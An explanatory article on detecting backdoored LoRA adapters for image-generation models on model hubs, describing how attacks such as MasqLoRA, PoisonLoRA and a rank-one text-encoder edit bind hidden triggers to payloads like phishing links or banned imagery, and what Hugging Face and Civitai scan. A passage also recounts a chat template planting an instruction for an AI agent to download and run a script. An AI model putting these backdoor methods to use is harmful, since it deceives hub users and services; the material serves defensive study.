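# Detecting backdoored LoRA adapters for text-to-image diffusion models on model-sharing hubs

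## Image LoRAs, trigger words and hidden triggers

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small file of weight changes that lets an image-generation model reproduce something new, such as a painter's style, a comic character or a particular car. The large model it modifies, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 or its successor SDXL, is called the base model. Hobbyists and companies share the LoRAs they make on model hubs, which are websites for distributing AI models. Civitai and Liblib specialise in image models, while Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, including image LoRAs.

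A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only on a particular input. In a backdoored image LoRA, that input is a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that the LoRA's public page doesn't mention. The trigger makes the LoRA produce the payload, which is content its maker chose, such as a logo, a scam link or a sexual or violent picture. On other prompts, the LoRA does what its page advertises. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a car LoRA that draws a cat when an everyday adjective comes before the word "car".

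Detecting a backdoored LoRA means deciding, from its weights or the pictures it produces, whether it contains a hidden trigger and payload. This is hard because most clean LoRAs also respond to trigger words.

### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture in three steps. First, the text encoder, a language model, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each vector has 768 numbers.

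The denoiser does most of the work. It starts from a small grid of random noise, estimates which part of the grid is noise, removes some of it and repeats. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, a study of poisoned LoRAs, used 30 rounds per image. In every round the denoiser consults the prompt through layers known as cross-attention. Each location in the half-formed picture produces a query, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

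softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Roughly, a token's key determines where in the image the token has influence, and its value determines what it adds there. Queries change as the image forms, but keys and values depend only on the text, as Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. Anyone with the model can therefore compute a prompt's keys and values without generating an image.

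Finally, a decoder expands the finished grid into a full-size image. Working on a compressed grid saves a good deal of computation, but each picture still takes dozens of passes through the denoiser, which has about 860 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Any detection method that judges a LoRA by its pictures has to repeat this process, known as rendering, many times.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use a type of network called a U-Net as the denoiser. Newer families such as FLUX use a transformer.

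### What a LoRA adds

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and leaves its maker with a complete new model to store and share. A LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a change to it, ΔW, which has to be the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W turns an input of length d_in into an output of length d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Makers keep r, the rank, small. When a user loads the LoRA, the layer uses W + αBA instead of W. The multiplier α is the strength, which users typically set between 0 and 1. At 0, the LoRA has no effect.

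One cross-attention matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns a token's 768 numbers into a key of 320 numbers, so it has 768 × 320 = 245,760 weights. A rank-16 LoRA for the same matrix needs 16 × 768 = 12,288 weights for A and 16 × 320 = 5,120 for B, or 17,408 in total, about a fourteenth as many. The saving grows with larger matrices, and a LoRA can skip layers altogether. One clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 LoRA in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues had 11 million weights, about 1.3% of the denoiser's count. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 22 megabytes. Chen and colleagues put the usual size of a LoRA at 2 to 200 megabytes, small enough that a user can keep dozens and try them one after another.

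LoRAs nearly always modify the denoiser and often the text encoder. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on screening for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), gives the most detailed survey of what makers do in practice. It covers 63,288 image LoRAs from one large hub. Rank 16 was the most common, at 47.4% of the files whose rank could be read. Most LoRAs changed both the attention layers and the denoiser's other linear layers, and only 13.1% changed attention alone. Of the 13,224 files with a detailed record from the training software, 49.5% had trained the text encoder. A scanner that examines only cross-attention will therefore miss part of what many LoRAs change.

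The formula also accounts for a LoRA's response to a word. A LoRA file contains no switch and no list of words, and its weight changes apply to every prompt. What varies is the size of their effect. Africa and colleagues offer an idealised rank-one case:

ΔW x = γ (aᵀx) w

Here x is the input to the layer, a is a cue direction, w is the direction that the LoRA adds to the output, and γ sets the overall size. The layer adds a lot of w when a word's vector lines up with a, and nothing when the two are at right angles. A rank-16 LoRA has up to sixteen pairs of a and w in each layer, and the vectors for real words are rarely at exact right angles to any a, so the LoRA slightly affects most prompts. Advertised and hidden trigger words work the same way, and the file format does not distinguish them.

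### How people choose and use LoRAs

According to Chen and colleagues, users choose LoRAs by their preview images, titles, community ratings and download counts, and have no practical way to inspect a file for safety. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of the hub's changelog, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written reviews, a "Hot" ranking and filters by base model.

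Users load a LoRA, type the trigger word that its page advertises for calling up the style or subject, and adjust the strength, for which Civitai pages usually recommend a value. Many also swap the base model. A LoRA works only within the model family its maker trained it on, since the matrices of an SDXL model have different shapes from those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it will generally run on the many community variants in that family. Users also load several LoRAs at once, and some merge them by adding the weight changes together, then upload the result as a new LoRA. The maker of a backdoor cannot control these choices, and a hub cannot predict them when it scans the upload.

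Counts of trained LoRAs can overstate how many are shared. Civitai's transparency report for 2024 counted 445,600 LoRAs that users trained on the site that year and 320,300 "resources", its word for models, LoRAs and similar files, that they made public. A larger figure that often circulates comes from the cloud company Runpod, which quotes a Civitai engineer as saying that the site trained 868,069 LoRAs on Runpod's machines in a single month. That is nearly twice Civitai's total for all of 2024. Runpod's page is undated but was online by June 2025. Training may have surged in 2025, or the engineer may have counted something looser than finished LoRAs; the page does not define the figure. The figure also does not measure publication, and a LoRA that its maker keeps private is no threat to other users.

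*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports an outside count of 232,164 assets published on Civitai from November 2022 to January 2025. Of these, 94.04% were adapters, such as LoRAs, which need a base model to work, and 4.28% were complete models. The overall total is lower than the one Civitai reported for 2024 alone, perhaps because Civitai counted versions separately or included files it later removed.

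Civitai's own figure works out to about 875 public uploads a day. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean files would raise eight or nine false alarms a day on this hub alone. The number of real backdoors is unknown, but probably much smaller.

Users downloaded resources from Civitai 291.4 million times in 2024. A single malicious file can reach many people, because the most popular LoRAs are downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times each, though most are downloaded far less. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) surveyed eight hubs and found 23,947 image models up to May 2026, 22,806 of them LoRAs, whose pages openly advertised content that hub policies prohibit or restrict. These models averaged 1,549 downloads on Civitai, 117 on Liblib and fewer than three on the smaller hub TensorArt.

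The hubs also differ in which base models their LoRAs modify, which affects how well detection results carry over from one hub to another. In *ImageGem* (2025), a dataset drawn from Civitai, 41% of the LoRAs modified Stable Diffusion 1.5, 31% modified Pony (a derivative of SDXL), 12% SDXL itself and 9% Flux.1. On the hub that Africa and colleagues sampled, FLUX models accounted for 68.7% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for only 4.0%. A detector tested only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore covers a good part of the first collection and almost none of the second. Civitai's on-site trainer still supported Stable Diffusion 1.5 in November 2026, alongside SDXL, Flux.1 and several newer families.

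### Responding to a trigger is normal

The manual for MonAI, an image-generation app, explains trigger words with a LoRA called Dissolve. With the LoRA loaded, the dissolve effect appears only when the prompt contains the word "dissolve". Without the manual, a tester could not tell this from a backdoor, because the LoRA is inactive on ordinary prompts and one particular word produces a strong and consistent change. The only differences are that the maker told people about the word and that users want the effect.

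Dissolve is not unusual, since listing trigger words is common practice. Wang and colleagues found that 77.19% of the models in their survey disclosed at least one trigger, and that those models averaged 11 each. One listed 499. The survey covers only models for harmful purposes, so the share among ordinary LoRAs may differ. The wording of a trigger doesn't help distinguish innocent LoRAs from suspect ones. The most common triggers in the survey were everyday image tags such as "1girl", "long hair" and "solo", while many others had little connection in meaning with what the model drew. Africa and colleagues found a rare or nonsense trigger word in 12.4% of the LoRAs with detailed records, but such words are also standard practice. DreamBooth, a widely used method for teaching a model a new subject, ties the subject to a rare token.

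Advertised triggers also change images in ways that an automated test could flag as signs of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues ran 170 of their models on 34 prompts each, with and without the advertised trigger words in front, and a vision-language model scored the images from 1 to 5. With the triggers, image quality rose from 3.83 to 4.00 and the match between image and prompt fell from 2.91 to 2.66. These shifts are modest and the scores are a model's judgement, but the direction makes sense because the trigger pulls the image towards what the model has learned, even when the rest of the prompt describes something else. A scanner that looked for words with this effect would find many in clean files.

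Checking whether the page discloses the trigger word helps, but it isn't enough. More than a fifth of the models in the same survey listed no trigger. Some LoRAs need none, and some makers presumably never wrote theirs down. If an undisclosed word produces the advertised character, the page is merely incomplete, but if it produces a scam link, the word is a backdoor. A scanner that finds a trigger therefore still has to work out what the trigger produces and whether that belongs with what the page offers. Even then, the maker's intent can be unclear. Chen and colleagues note that someone who plants a brand's logo could pass it off as a random artefact of image generation, and a maker whose training pictures happened to contain a logo might truthfully say the same.

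The openly harmful LoRAs that Wang and colleagues catalogued have titles, tags and sample images that show their purpose, which a moderator can act on. The page for a backdoored LoRA is accurate but leaves out the backdoor.

### Who sets off the payload

Chen and colleagues divide the threat according to who types the trigger.

In one kind of attack, an innocent user triggers the payload with ordinary words. The maker ties the payload to a common idea, and anyone who has the LoRA loaded and writes a prompt about that idea gets the maker's content in the image. Two examples are a sportswear logo that appears when people ask for sports scenes, and phishing links (lures to fraudulent websites) drawn into images on a popular theme. The victims are the users and anyone who sees the images they post. The attack is worthwhile only if many people use the trigger, which limits how obscure it can be.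 In principle, a tester who ran enough realistic prompts through the LoRA would have a fair chance of hitting the trigger, but covering everyday vocabulary may take a lot of compute because each image needs dozens of denoising passes.

In the other situation, the trigger is secret. The public uses the LoRA for a good, harmless style or character, while the few people who know the trigger use it to make sexual or violent images that the hub bans. Chen and colleagues suggest that a maker could sell the trigger, or could use such a LoRA to damage a service that runs it. The risk to services matters because much image generation happens on the hubs' own machines. Civitai reported that 599.6 million images and videos were generated on its site in 2024. Ordinary users of the LoRA may never notice anything wrong. The harm falls on the hub, on any service that has adopted the file, and on people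 whose likeness the images exploit.

A secret key can be any string. Its maker wants the accidental activation rate (the share of ordinary prompts that produce the payload without the trigger) to be as close to zero as possible, since a stray explicit image in a user's gallery would expose the backdoor. Testing with realistic prompts is therefore close to useless, however many a hub runs. Evidence has to come from the weights, from a search that can reach strings nobody would type by chance, or from detecting the key when someone uses it.

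## How a hidden trigger alters an image LoRA

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to train a LoRA on pictures with some deliberately wrong captions. For example, most of the data pairs "car" with a photograph of a car, and a minority pairs "cool car" with a photograph of a cat. Lyu and colleagues trained ordinary LoRAs on data of this kind with three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), and the backdoor mostly failed. For each target, they generated 5,000 images with the trigger phrase and had a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge what each image showed. The attack success rate, the share of triggered images that contain the target, was 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

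Lyu and colleagues call the cause "semantic conflict". The text encoder gives "car" and "cool car" similar vectors, because the phrases mean nearly the same thing. A LoRA's change to a layer is linear, so the gap between its responses to two vectors depends only on the gap between the vectors:

ΔW x₂ − ΔW x₁ = ΔW (x₂ − x₁)

When x₂ − x₁ is short, the layer has to magnify it greatly to turn a car into a cat, without changing its output for any other phrase near "car". The two sets of training examples also push the same few weights in opposite directions. Lyu and colleagues compare a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which passes broad, smooth changes and suppresses sharp local ones. As a result, the trained LoRA behaves erratically and seldom draws the cat.

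This explanation fits the result, but it can't be complete. Chen and colleagues tried plain poisoning with secret keys, strings that have little to do with the LoRA's subject and so should cause little conflict. The success rate was 0% for bloody images and about 1% for sexual ones, which they attribute to the combination of low rank and a small training set.

A few miscaptioned pictures in a hobbyist's dataset are unlikely to leave a trigger that works nearly every time, so a defender who finds such a trigger can infer that someone probably planted it on purpose. A logo that appears in every training picture is different, because the LoRA learns it as part of the subject. The published attacks that work either add something to ordinary training or skip training and edit the weights directly.

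### Making one phrase an alias for another

After this failure, Lyu and colleagues built MasqLoRA, which gives the denoiser an easier job. It trains the LoRA's text-encoder weights until the trigger phrase has almost the same vector as the target:

T_LoRA(trigger) ≈ T_base(target)

With the LoRA loaded, the text encoder (T_LoRA) maps "cool car" to roughly the vector that the text encoder alone (T_base) produces for "cat". The base model's denoiser can already draw cats from that vector. MasqLoRA also pushes the trigger's vector away from the one for "car" and trains the denoiser's LoRA weights on the poisoned pictures, so the finished file carries the backdoor in the LoRA weights for both the text encoder and the denoiser.

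The success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. Without the step that moves the trigger's vector, it was low again, which supports the idea that the alias is the main reason the attack succeeds. But a maker can't pull the vector too hard. When Lyu and colleagues did, prompts for a plain "car" began to produce cats too.

MasqLoRA degraded clean images only slightly on all three of the usual measures. The CLIP score, which uses a separate model called CLIP to rate how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 32.36 with a clean LoRA to 31.42 with MasqLoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 32.61 to 32.01 on SDXL. FID measures the difference between the overall statistics of two sets of images, and LPIPS measures how different two images look when they come from the same prompt and starting noise. Lower is better for both. Compared with a clean LoRA on Stable Diffusion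 1.5, MasqLoRA had an FID of 15.97 and an LPIPS of 0.118.

Those two numbers mean little without a baseline. The LoRAs from the failed experiment, which had almost no working backdoor, scored 15.54 and 0.117. Most of the measured difference seems to come from training a second LoRA at all, and the working backdoor adds very little. A hub that compared image quality on ordinary prompts would find almost no evidence of the backdoor.

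Lyu and colleagues put six categories of unsafe content, including nudity, gore and self-harm, into LoRAs for six art styles. The trigger was a phrase that many people add to prompts. Attack success rates ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% across the 36 combinations of category and style. FID on clean prompts was between 28.6 and 32.7, about twice the figure for the car LoRAs. This could mean that unsafe payloads are harder to hide, but the paper gives no matching figure for a clean style LoRA, so the backdoor may not be the reason.

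The backdoored files were also larger. MasqLoRA had 28 million weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 11 million for the clean LoRA, and 210 million against 140 million on SDXL. Size is a poor clue in practice, because makers of clean LoRAs choose many different ranks and sets of layers, and a hub has no clean version of the same LoRA to compare with. The jump in the trigger's vector is a better clue. With a clean LoRA loaded, "car" and "cool car" stay about as similar as they were in the base model, but with MasqLoRA their similarity drops sharply. Lyu and colleagues propose an audit based on that drop.

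*LoRango* (2026), a paper on backdoors that need two LoRAs to work, tested MasqLoRA for comparison and found it somewhat weaker than first reported, with a 90.3% success rate on SDXL over 3,000 images. Both papers used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, so the gap presumably comes from the choice of targets and prompts, or from an imperfect reproduction. *LoRango* also tried MasqLoRA on two newer models that use transformers as denoisers, where it succeeded on 4 of 20 images with Stable Diffusion 3 and 5 of 20 with FLUX. These samples are tiny, and researchers have no incentive to tune a method that competes with their own. Still, FLUX LoRAs dominate at least one large hub, and the best evidence for this attack comes from older models.

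### A common word or a secret key

Chen and colleagues' PoisonLoRA attack has a common-word version, aimed at innocent users, and a secret-key version. The two change the LoRA file in different ways.

When the trigger is a common word, the attacker trains a new LoRA that imitates a popular one on ordinary prompts and adds the payload when the word appears. This version presumably needs training pictures because the base model would not have learned to draw a made-up phishing address.

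The secret-key version starts from somebody else's clean LoRA and edits only the cross-attention weights that turn text into keys and values. The edited weights produce almost the same output for the secret key as they previously produced for words for banned content, and they process other prompts as before. This is the same principle as in MasqLoRA, applied one step later. The key's text vector doesn't change, but the layers that read it now process it as if it were a different vector. This kind of alias can only produce content that the base model and the original LoRA can already draw.

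If someone adds a backdoor by editing a LoRA that is already on the hub, and changes nothing else, subtracting the original's weights from the edited copy's would show which layers were altered. The hub would need to know which LoRA is the original.

Chen and colleagues tested each of four payloads on five popular Civitai LoRAs, for 20 configurations in all. They used a base model from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family and 500 images per setting. The table gives the range across the five LoRAs. The accidental activation rates cover prompts with and without the advertised trigger word, and have the clean LoRA's rate subtracted.

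| Payload | Activated by | Success, hidden trigger plus advertised word | Success, hidden trigger alone | Accidental activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing link | Common word | 86.4–97.8% | 10.8–88.6% | 0–2% |
| Brand logo | Common word | 91.2–96.4% | 90.6–93.7% | 0–6% |
| Sexual images | Secret key | 47.8–96.6% | 84.8–99.2% | 0–6% |
| Bloody images | Secret key | 28.4–98.8% | 90.0–100% | 0% |

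For common-word triggers, Chen and colleagues use the first success column as their main result, because victims use the LoRA for its advertised purpose. For secret keys, they use the second, because someone who knows the key can type it alone. By these measures, success ranged from 84.8% to 100% and averaged 93%.

How well a hidden trigger works can depend on whether the prompt also contains the LoRA's advertised trigger word. One phishing LoRA produced its link in 97.8% of images when the advertised word was also present, but in only 10.8% when it wasn't. A LoRA with a secret key for bloody images showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 98% of the time with the key alone and 28.4% of the time with the advertised word added. A scanner that renders images for each candidate trigger should therefore test it with and without the advertised word.

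The accidental activation rates are low, but they are rough estimates. All of them are multiples of 2%, which suggests a count over 50 prompts, and a true rate of up to about 6% could still produce no payload in 50 tries. At a rate of 2%, someone who made 50 ordinary images would have roughly a 64% chance of seeing the payload at least once. When Chen and colleagues ran the brand LoRAs on Civitai's own image generator, 4% to 9% of ordinary prompts produced the logo. The phishing links never appeared by accident there.

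However, a single image containing the logo doesn't prove that a LoRA is backdoored. When prompts for a clean LoRA included the hidden trigger word for the brand payload, 4% of the images contained the logo, because the base model was trained on many images of branded clothing.

Chen and colleagues adapted six older attacks, four designed for full models and two for LoRAs, to the same small training sets. None produced a phishing link or a bloody image. Their success rates were at most 2% for sexual images and between 3.2% and 7.4% for the logo, where the clean LoRA scored 4%. PoisonLoRA's success rates were between 87.4% and 97.2%.

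Older attacks can work in a LoRA. For *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) built 120 backdoored LoRAs with VillanDiffusion, one of the attacks that failed for Chen and colleagues, and checked that they produced both clean and backdoored images well. The results probably differ because VillanDiffusion used far more training data than ordinary public LoRAs do. The near-zero results are therefore better evidence about low-resource attacks that must also keep the LoRA attractive than about what the file format can hold.

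Rank-4 LoRAs almost never produced the phishing link, and the success rate rose with rank before levelling off. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a file is free of this payload, but attacks on the text encoder show that it is not much evidence against simpler ones.

### A backdoor in the text encoder alone

Hubs also share replacement text encoders, which users install in place of the standard one. The three most popular on Civitai had 114,700, 64,000 and 18,200 downloads when Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, examined them as a route for backdoors. Their attack adds a rank-one change to a single layer in the middle of the text encoder:

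E′x = Ex + (vᵀx) u

E is the layer's original weight matrix, E′ is the altered one, and x is the input. The vector v picks out the trigger, and u moves the output so that the rest of the encoder produces a vector close to the target's. The change has the same form as the idealised rank-one LoRA of Africa and colleagues.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average success rate was 91%, and FID on clean prompts rose only from 23.80 to 24.17. The change also worked on FLUX, which uses a different text encoder, T5. It made "dog" produce a cat in 95% of images, although FID rose more, from 29.48 to 32.75. Scanning FLUX's text encoder is therefore still worthwhile, even though MasqLoRA performed poorly on that model. Li and colleagues also planted five backdoors in one encoder and still had an average success rate of 91.6%.

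The altered matrix has 2.36 million weights, but a rank-one change to it can be stored as a LoRA with only 3,840 numbers, 768 for one vector and 3,072 for the other. A backdoor that swaps one concept for another can fit in a small part of a LoRA, so neither a small file nor a low rank rules one out.

If a rank-one change can give a word a new meaning, low rank does not by itself prevent a backdoor, so it does not fully explain why plain poisoning fails. Li and colleagues made a look-alike character act as a trigger with 95.4% success, although the altered prompt looks almost the same to a human reader. Plain poisoning seems to fail because ordinary training has trouble finding such a low-rank change while also learning the LoRA's advertised subject from a few pictures.

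Loading an ordinary LoRA on top sometimes interfered with the backdoor. With five Civitai LoRAs unrelated to the trigger, the backdoor's success rate averaged 88%. With five dog LoRAs, whose subject overlapped with the trigger, it averaged 64%, and one blocked the backdoor completely. A test of a text encoder should therefore include a run with no LoRA loaded.

Published success rates deserve some caution because they can vary widely between tests. EvilEdit, an earlier attack that edits the base model's cross-attention weights, scored 98.3% in the tests of Lyu and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 12.75% in those of Li and colleagues on the same model, and 73.2% in *LoRango* on SDXL. The tests used different targets and prompts, and in some cases different judges. A detector that does well against one laboratory's copy of an attack may have been tested on a weak copy.

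### The trace of a repeated word

These attacks change different parts of a LoRA. MasqLoRA alters the text encoder and the denoiser, PoisonLoRA alters only the denoiser, and an attack like that of Li and colleagues needs to alter only the text encoder. All of them produce an unusually strong response to the trigger, and Liu and Zhang explain why training has this effect.

Consider a cross-attention layer that turns text vectors into keys or values. In plain gradient descent, each training example changes the layer's weights by −η δ hᵀ, where h is the incoming text vector, δ is the error signal at the layer's output and η is the size of the step. The trigger's vector varies a little with the rest of the caption, so one can write it as h̄ + ε, a part common to all captions plus a remainder. If the remainders are small or cancel out, the changes from n captions that contain the trigger add up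 to

ΔW ≈ −η (δ₁ + … + δₙ) h̄ᵀ

and the layer's extra response to any other vector h is

ΔW h ≈ −η (δ₁ + … + δₙ) (h̄ᵀh)

The last factor, h̄ᵀh, is large only when h resembles the trigger. Each additional caption containing the trigger adds a term to the sum, and the response grows if the error signals point in similar directions. For the text encoder, Liu and Zhang make a similar but looser argument that training should move the trigger's vector further than the vectors of unrelated words.

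The derivation simplifies training considerably. Real training updates the two thin matrices A and B, not ΔW directly, with step sizes that vary by weight. To check the prediction, Liu and Zhang took one example of each attack, varied the share of training captions that contained the trigger, and ranked every word and word fragment in the text encoder's vocabulary by how strongly the LoRA responded to it. As the share rose, the trigger generally moved towards the top of the ranking.

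This argument doesn't cover PoisonLoRA's secret-key version, because that version involves no captions. The secret key should still stand out, because the edited weights have to give it the attention keys and values of a quite different phrase, and a layer can't change its output that much without a large response.

A LoRA may also respond strongly to words whose vectors are similar to its trigger's, such as "fashionable" when the trigger is "fashion". Liu and Zhang found that most of a trigger's neighbours, and most fragments of a longer trigger, could set off the payload. A scanner therefore only has to get close to the trigger to find it. If the maker chose a common word, these neighbours also make the payload more likely to appear by accident.

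The derivation applies whether or not the repeated word is malicious. A maker who puts the advertised trigger word in every caption gives it the same boost, and Liu and Zhang found that the advertised words of clean LoRAs also drew strong responses.

### Planted responses that protect people

Even an undisclosed word that produces an unrelated picture can have an innocent explanation, because some researchers plant such responses to prevent misuse. *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Textual Inversion embeddings. Each embedding adds one new word to the model for a person, object or place, and is smaller than a LoRA, at about 30 kilobytes for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

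The creator of the embedding chooses a list of sensitive words and trains the embedding to produce a harmless picture when a prompt combines any of them with the new word. In one test, the new word stood for the Eiffel Tower and "on fire" was on the list. A prompt for the tower on fire produced a red teapot, while prompts for paintings of the tower worked as usual.

Wu and colleagues tested four kinds of misuse (deception, sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content) on two base models, and asked 100 people whether the images matched the prompts. With the protected embeddings, 95% to 100% of the images failed to show what the misuser had asked for, compared with 2% to 47% with ordinary embeddings. The protection worked wherever the sensitive word appeared in the prompt, and the word "fire" alone triggered it. On ordinary prompts, images from the protected embeddings resembled the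 real subject slightly less than those from ordinary embeddings in six of eight comparisons.

Other researchers have proposed similar protections elsewhere in the supply chain. *LoRAShield* (2025) has the hub edit a LoRA's weights so that it no longer works with concepts its creator has prohibited. *PersGuard* (2025) puts a backdoor in the base model, so that if someone fine-tunes it on protected pictures, such as photographs of a person who has not consented, the resulting model draws a substitute object or leaves the subject out.

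From the weights alone, a protective response like those Wu and colleagues plant looks much like a malicious one. Both tie particular words to unrelated content, so a scanner that flags unexpected responses would flag both. The generated images are more informative because they can show whether the content is harmful, like a scam link, or harmless, like a teapot. Creators could also privately tell the hub which words they censor, so that it could dismiss those alarms without giving misusers a list of words to avoid.

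## What model hubs check when a LoRA is uploaded

A backdoor leaves evidence in a LoRA's weights and in the images generated when someone types the trigger. Most checks on model hubs cover neither. Chen and colleagues concluded that Civitai and Liblib examine visible material, such as text and images, and have no tools for finding malicious behaviour in weights. Hugging Face does scan weight files, but for malware. A few checks could still expose a backdoor indirectly, mostly after people have started using the LoRA.

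### Hugging Face: scanning files for code

According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV each time an owner changes a model. Each file should show an "ok" or "infected" badge within a few minutes. If any file looks unsafe, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove it. Hugging Face also lists a scanner for pickle files, one for secrets such as passwords, and two from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

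A file in pickle, Python's own format for saving data, can contain instructions that run when someone loads it. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* therefore advises treating .pkl, .pt, .pth and .bin files as higher risk and choosing safetensors where possible. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a text header that names them, and most image LoRAs now come in this format.

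The "safe" in safetensors refers only to code. The weights in a backdoored LoRA are as valid as those in a clean one, so the antivirus program flags neither. JFrog's scanner, Xray, flags models that run code while they load, then checks whether that code is malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types that Xray can scan, and safetensors isn't among them, presumably because it contains no code.

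The header might contain clues to a backdoor, since training software often records the tags from the training captions there. Chen and colleagues used such tags as hints when they tested a search for hidden triggers. A tag unrelated to the LoRA's page would be worth a closer look. But many files have no such record, and Africa and colleagues found a detailed one in only about a fifth of the LoRAs they surveyed.

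*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) illustrates what file checks can catch. It reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, which found malicious files in five. Those five had 2,428 downloads in total, and all were language models in GGUF, a format for running such models on one's own computer.

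In the larger of the two campaigns, the uploader hid a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The program sat after the end of the model's data, where the loading software never reads. The uploader later changed the chat template, a small script that formats each message before the model reads it. The new template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it.

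The other campaign is closer to a backdoored LoRA because it had a hidden trigger and a payload. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. But anyone can read the template's logic, whereas a LoRA's trigger exists only as a pattern across thousands or millions of numbers.

An image LoRA in safetensors format normally has no chat template, and the safetensors loader rejects a file that contains anything beyond its declared arrays, so it offers neither hiding place. Düzgün's scan provides no evidence about behaviour stored in weights, in image LoRAs or any other model. It did expose gaps in the checks that hubs already run. All five models were still online when Düzgün published, even though the hub scans files at every change, and Düzgün warns that antivirus engines don't detect the program while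 it is compressed.

### Civitai: copies, listings and generated images

Civitai now runs two sites, civitai.red and the stricter civitai.com. According to a competitor's marketing page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, the site split in April 2026, when the full catalogue and the mature content moved to civitai.red. A model that appears on both sites has one set of files, so a backdoor in those files reaches both audiences.

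Civitai can scan for malware with ClamAV, the antivirus program Hugging Face also uses. The *ModelClamScan* entry in Civitai's developer reference describes running ClamAV on a model file but doesn't specify which uploads are scanned.

Since October 2026, Civitai has also stopped users from publishing a model file that is already live on another creator's page, and it unpublishes copies that it finds when it scans a file, according to the changelog that Releasebot reproduces. Chen and colleagues found that both Civitai and Liblib used hash matching to stop people from reposting others' work. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and files that differ at all almost certainly have different hashes.

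Hash matching doesn't connect a backdoored version of a popular LoRA with the original because the files differ, but comparing their weights can. Once someone has confirmed that a file is backdoored, the hub can use its hash to find and block every exact copy. This works only within one hub unless hubs share their lists of blocked hashes.

The next check covers the LoRA's page. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's article about its moderation, lists automated scanning of model descriptions, comments and usernames, and classification of every kind of uploaded image. Chen and colleagues add that human reviewers look at preview images. Since November 2026, creators have been able to give a model a separate title, description and cover on each Civitai site. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content as they type and again when they save it.

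These checks are unlikely to find a hidden trigger, because the uploader writes the description and picks the pictures. They would catch one only if the payload appeared in a preview image by accident and the uploader missed it. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about moderation in general, since hubs rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions, tags, trigger words and sample images.

Civitai has more information about LoRAs trained on its own site than about outside uploads, but it now checks less of it. In October 2026 it stopped checking the captions of training images and kept only the check on the trigger word the creator declares. A moderator would expect to find an undeclared second trigger in the captions, so the change weakens moderation in principle. In practice the loss is probably small, because the attacks that work need more than miscaptioned images and attackers would prepare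 those LoRAs elsewhere. A LoRA that comes straight from Civitai's trainer may even deserve more trust than an outside upload, especially if its creator uses the option to publish the training data with it.

A payload is most likely to be checked when the image is made on Civitai's own generator. At the start of 2025, the hub relied on text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations, along with OpenAI's moderation service for prompts. In March 2025 it added a vision-language model to check the generated pictures. By November 2025 it also screened for celebrities and other real people, and had partnered with Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, to detect child sexual abuse material. In the autumn of 2026, the generator showed a placeholder for each new image until it had a maturity rating.

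If a user types a harmless prompt and a LoRA produces a sexual or violent picture, the prompt filter should not flag the prompt, but the image classifier may flag the picture. A hub that counted these events for each LoRA would have good evidence of a backdoor if the same LoRA did this for many users. *From Regex to Real-Time* describes no such count. Assigning events to LoRAs would also need care, because a user may have several loaded at once and only one may be responsible.

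This check has no effect on people who download the file and run it on their own computers, which is what someone with a secret key would probably do. It also works only if the payload belongs to a category the classifier looks for. Sexual and violent images do, but a sportswear logo is acceptable in most pictures, and a web address may look like a watermark.

User reports also miss backdoors triggered by a secret key, because ordinary users have nothing to report. Besides ratings and reviews, Civitai has had a game since May 2025, Knights of New Order, in which volunteers judge how mature images are. Players submit millions of ratings a month, and a new version in November 2026 pays them in site currency for correct votes. Ratings, reviews and the game could help against a backdoor with a common trigger word, since its victims see the payload.

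Victims may not realise that the LoRA is at fault. When Chen and colleagues put their trigger word for the brand payload into prompts for a popular base model with no LoRA loaded, 13.8% of the images still contained the logo. With five clean LoRAs, the figure ranged from 4.4% to 11%. A user who occasionally sees the logo has little reason to complain, although a phishing link should look more suspicious. Reports also take time to arrive. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, variants of popular LoRAs gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. The researchers don't specify whether those variants were clean, but if every poisoned upload was private, as they state, the variants must have been clean.

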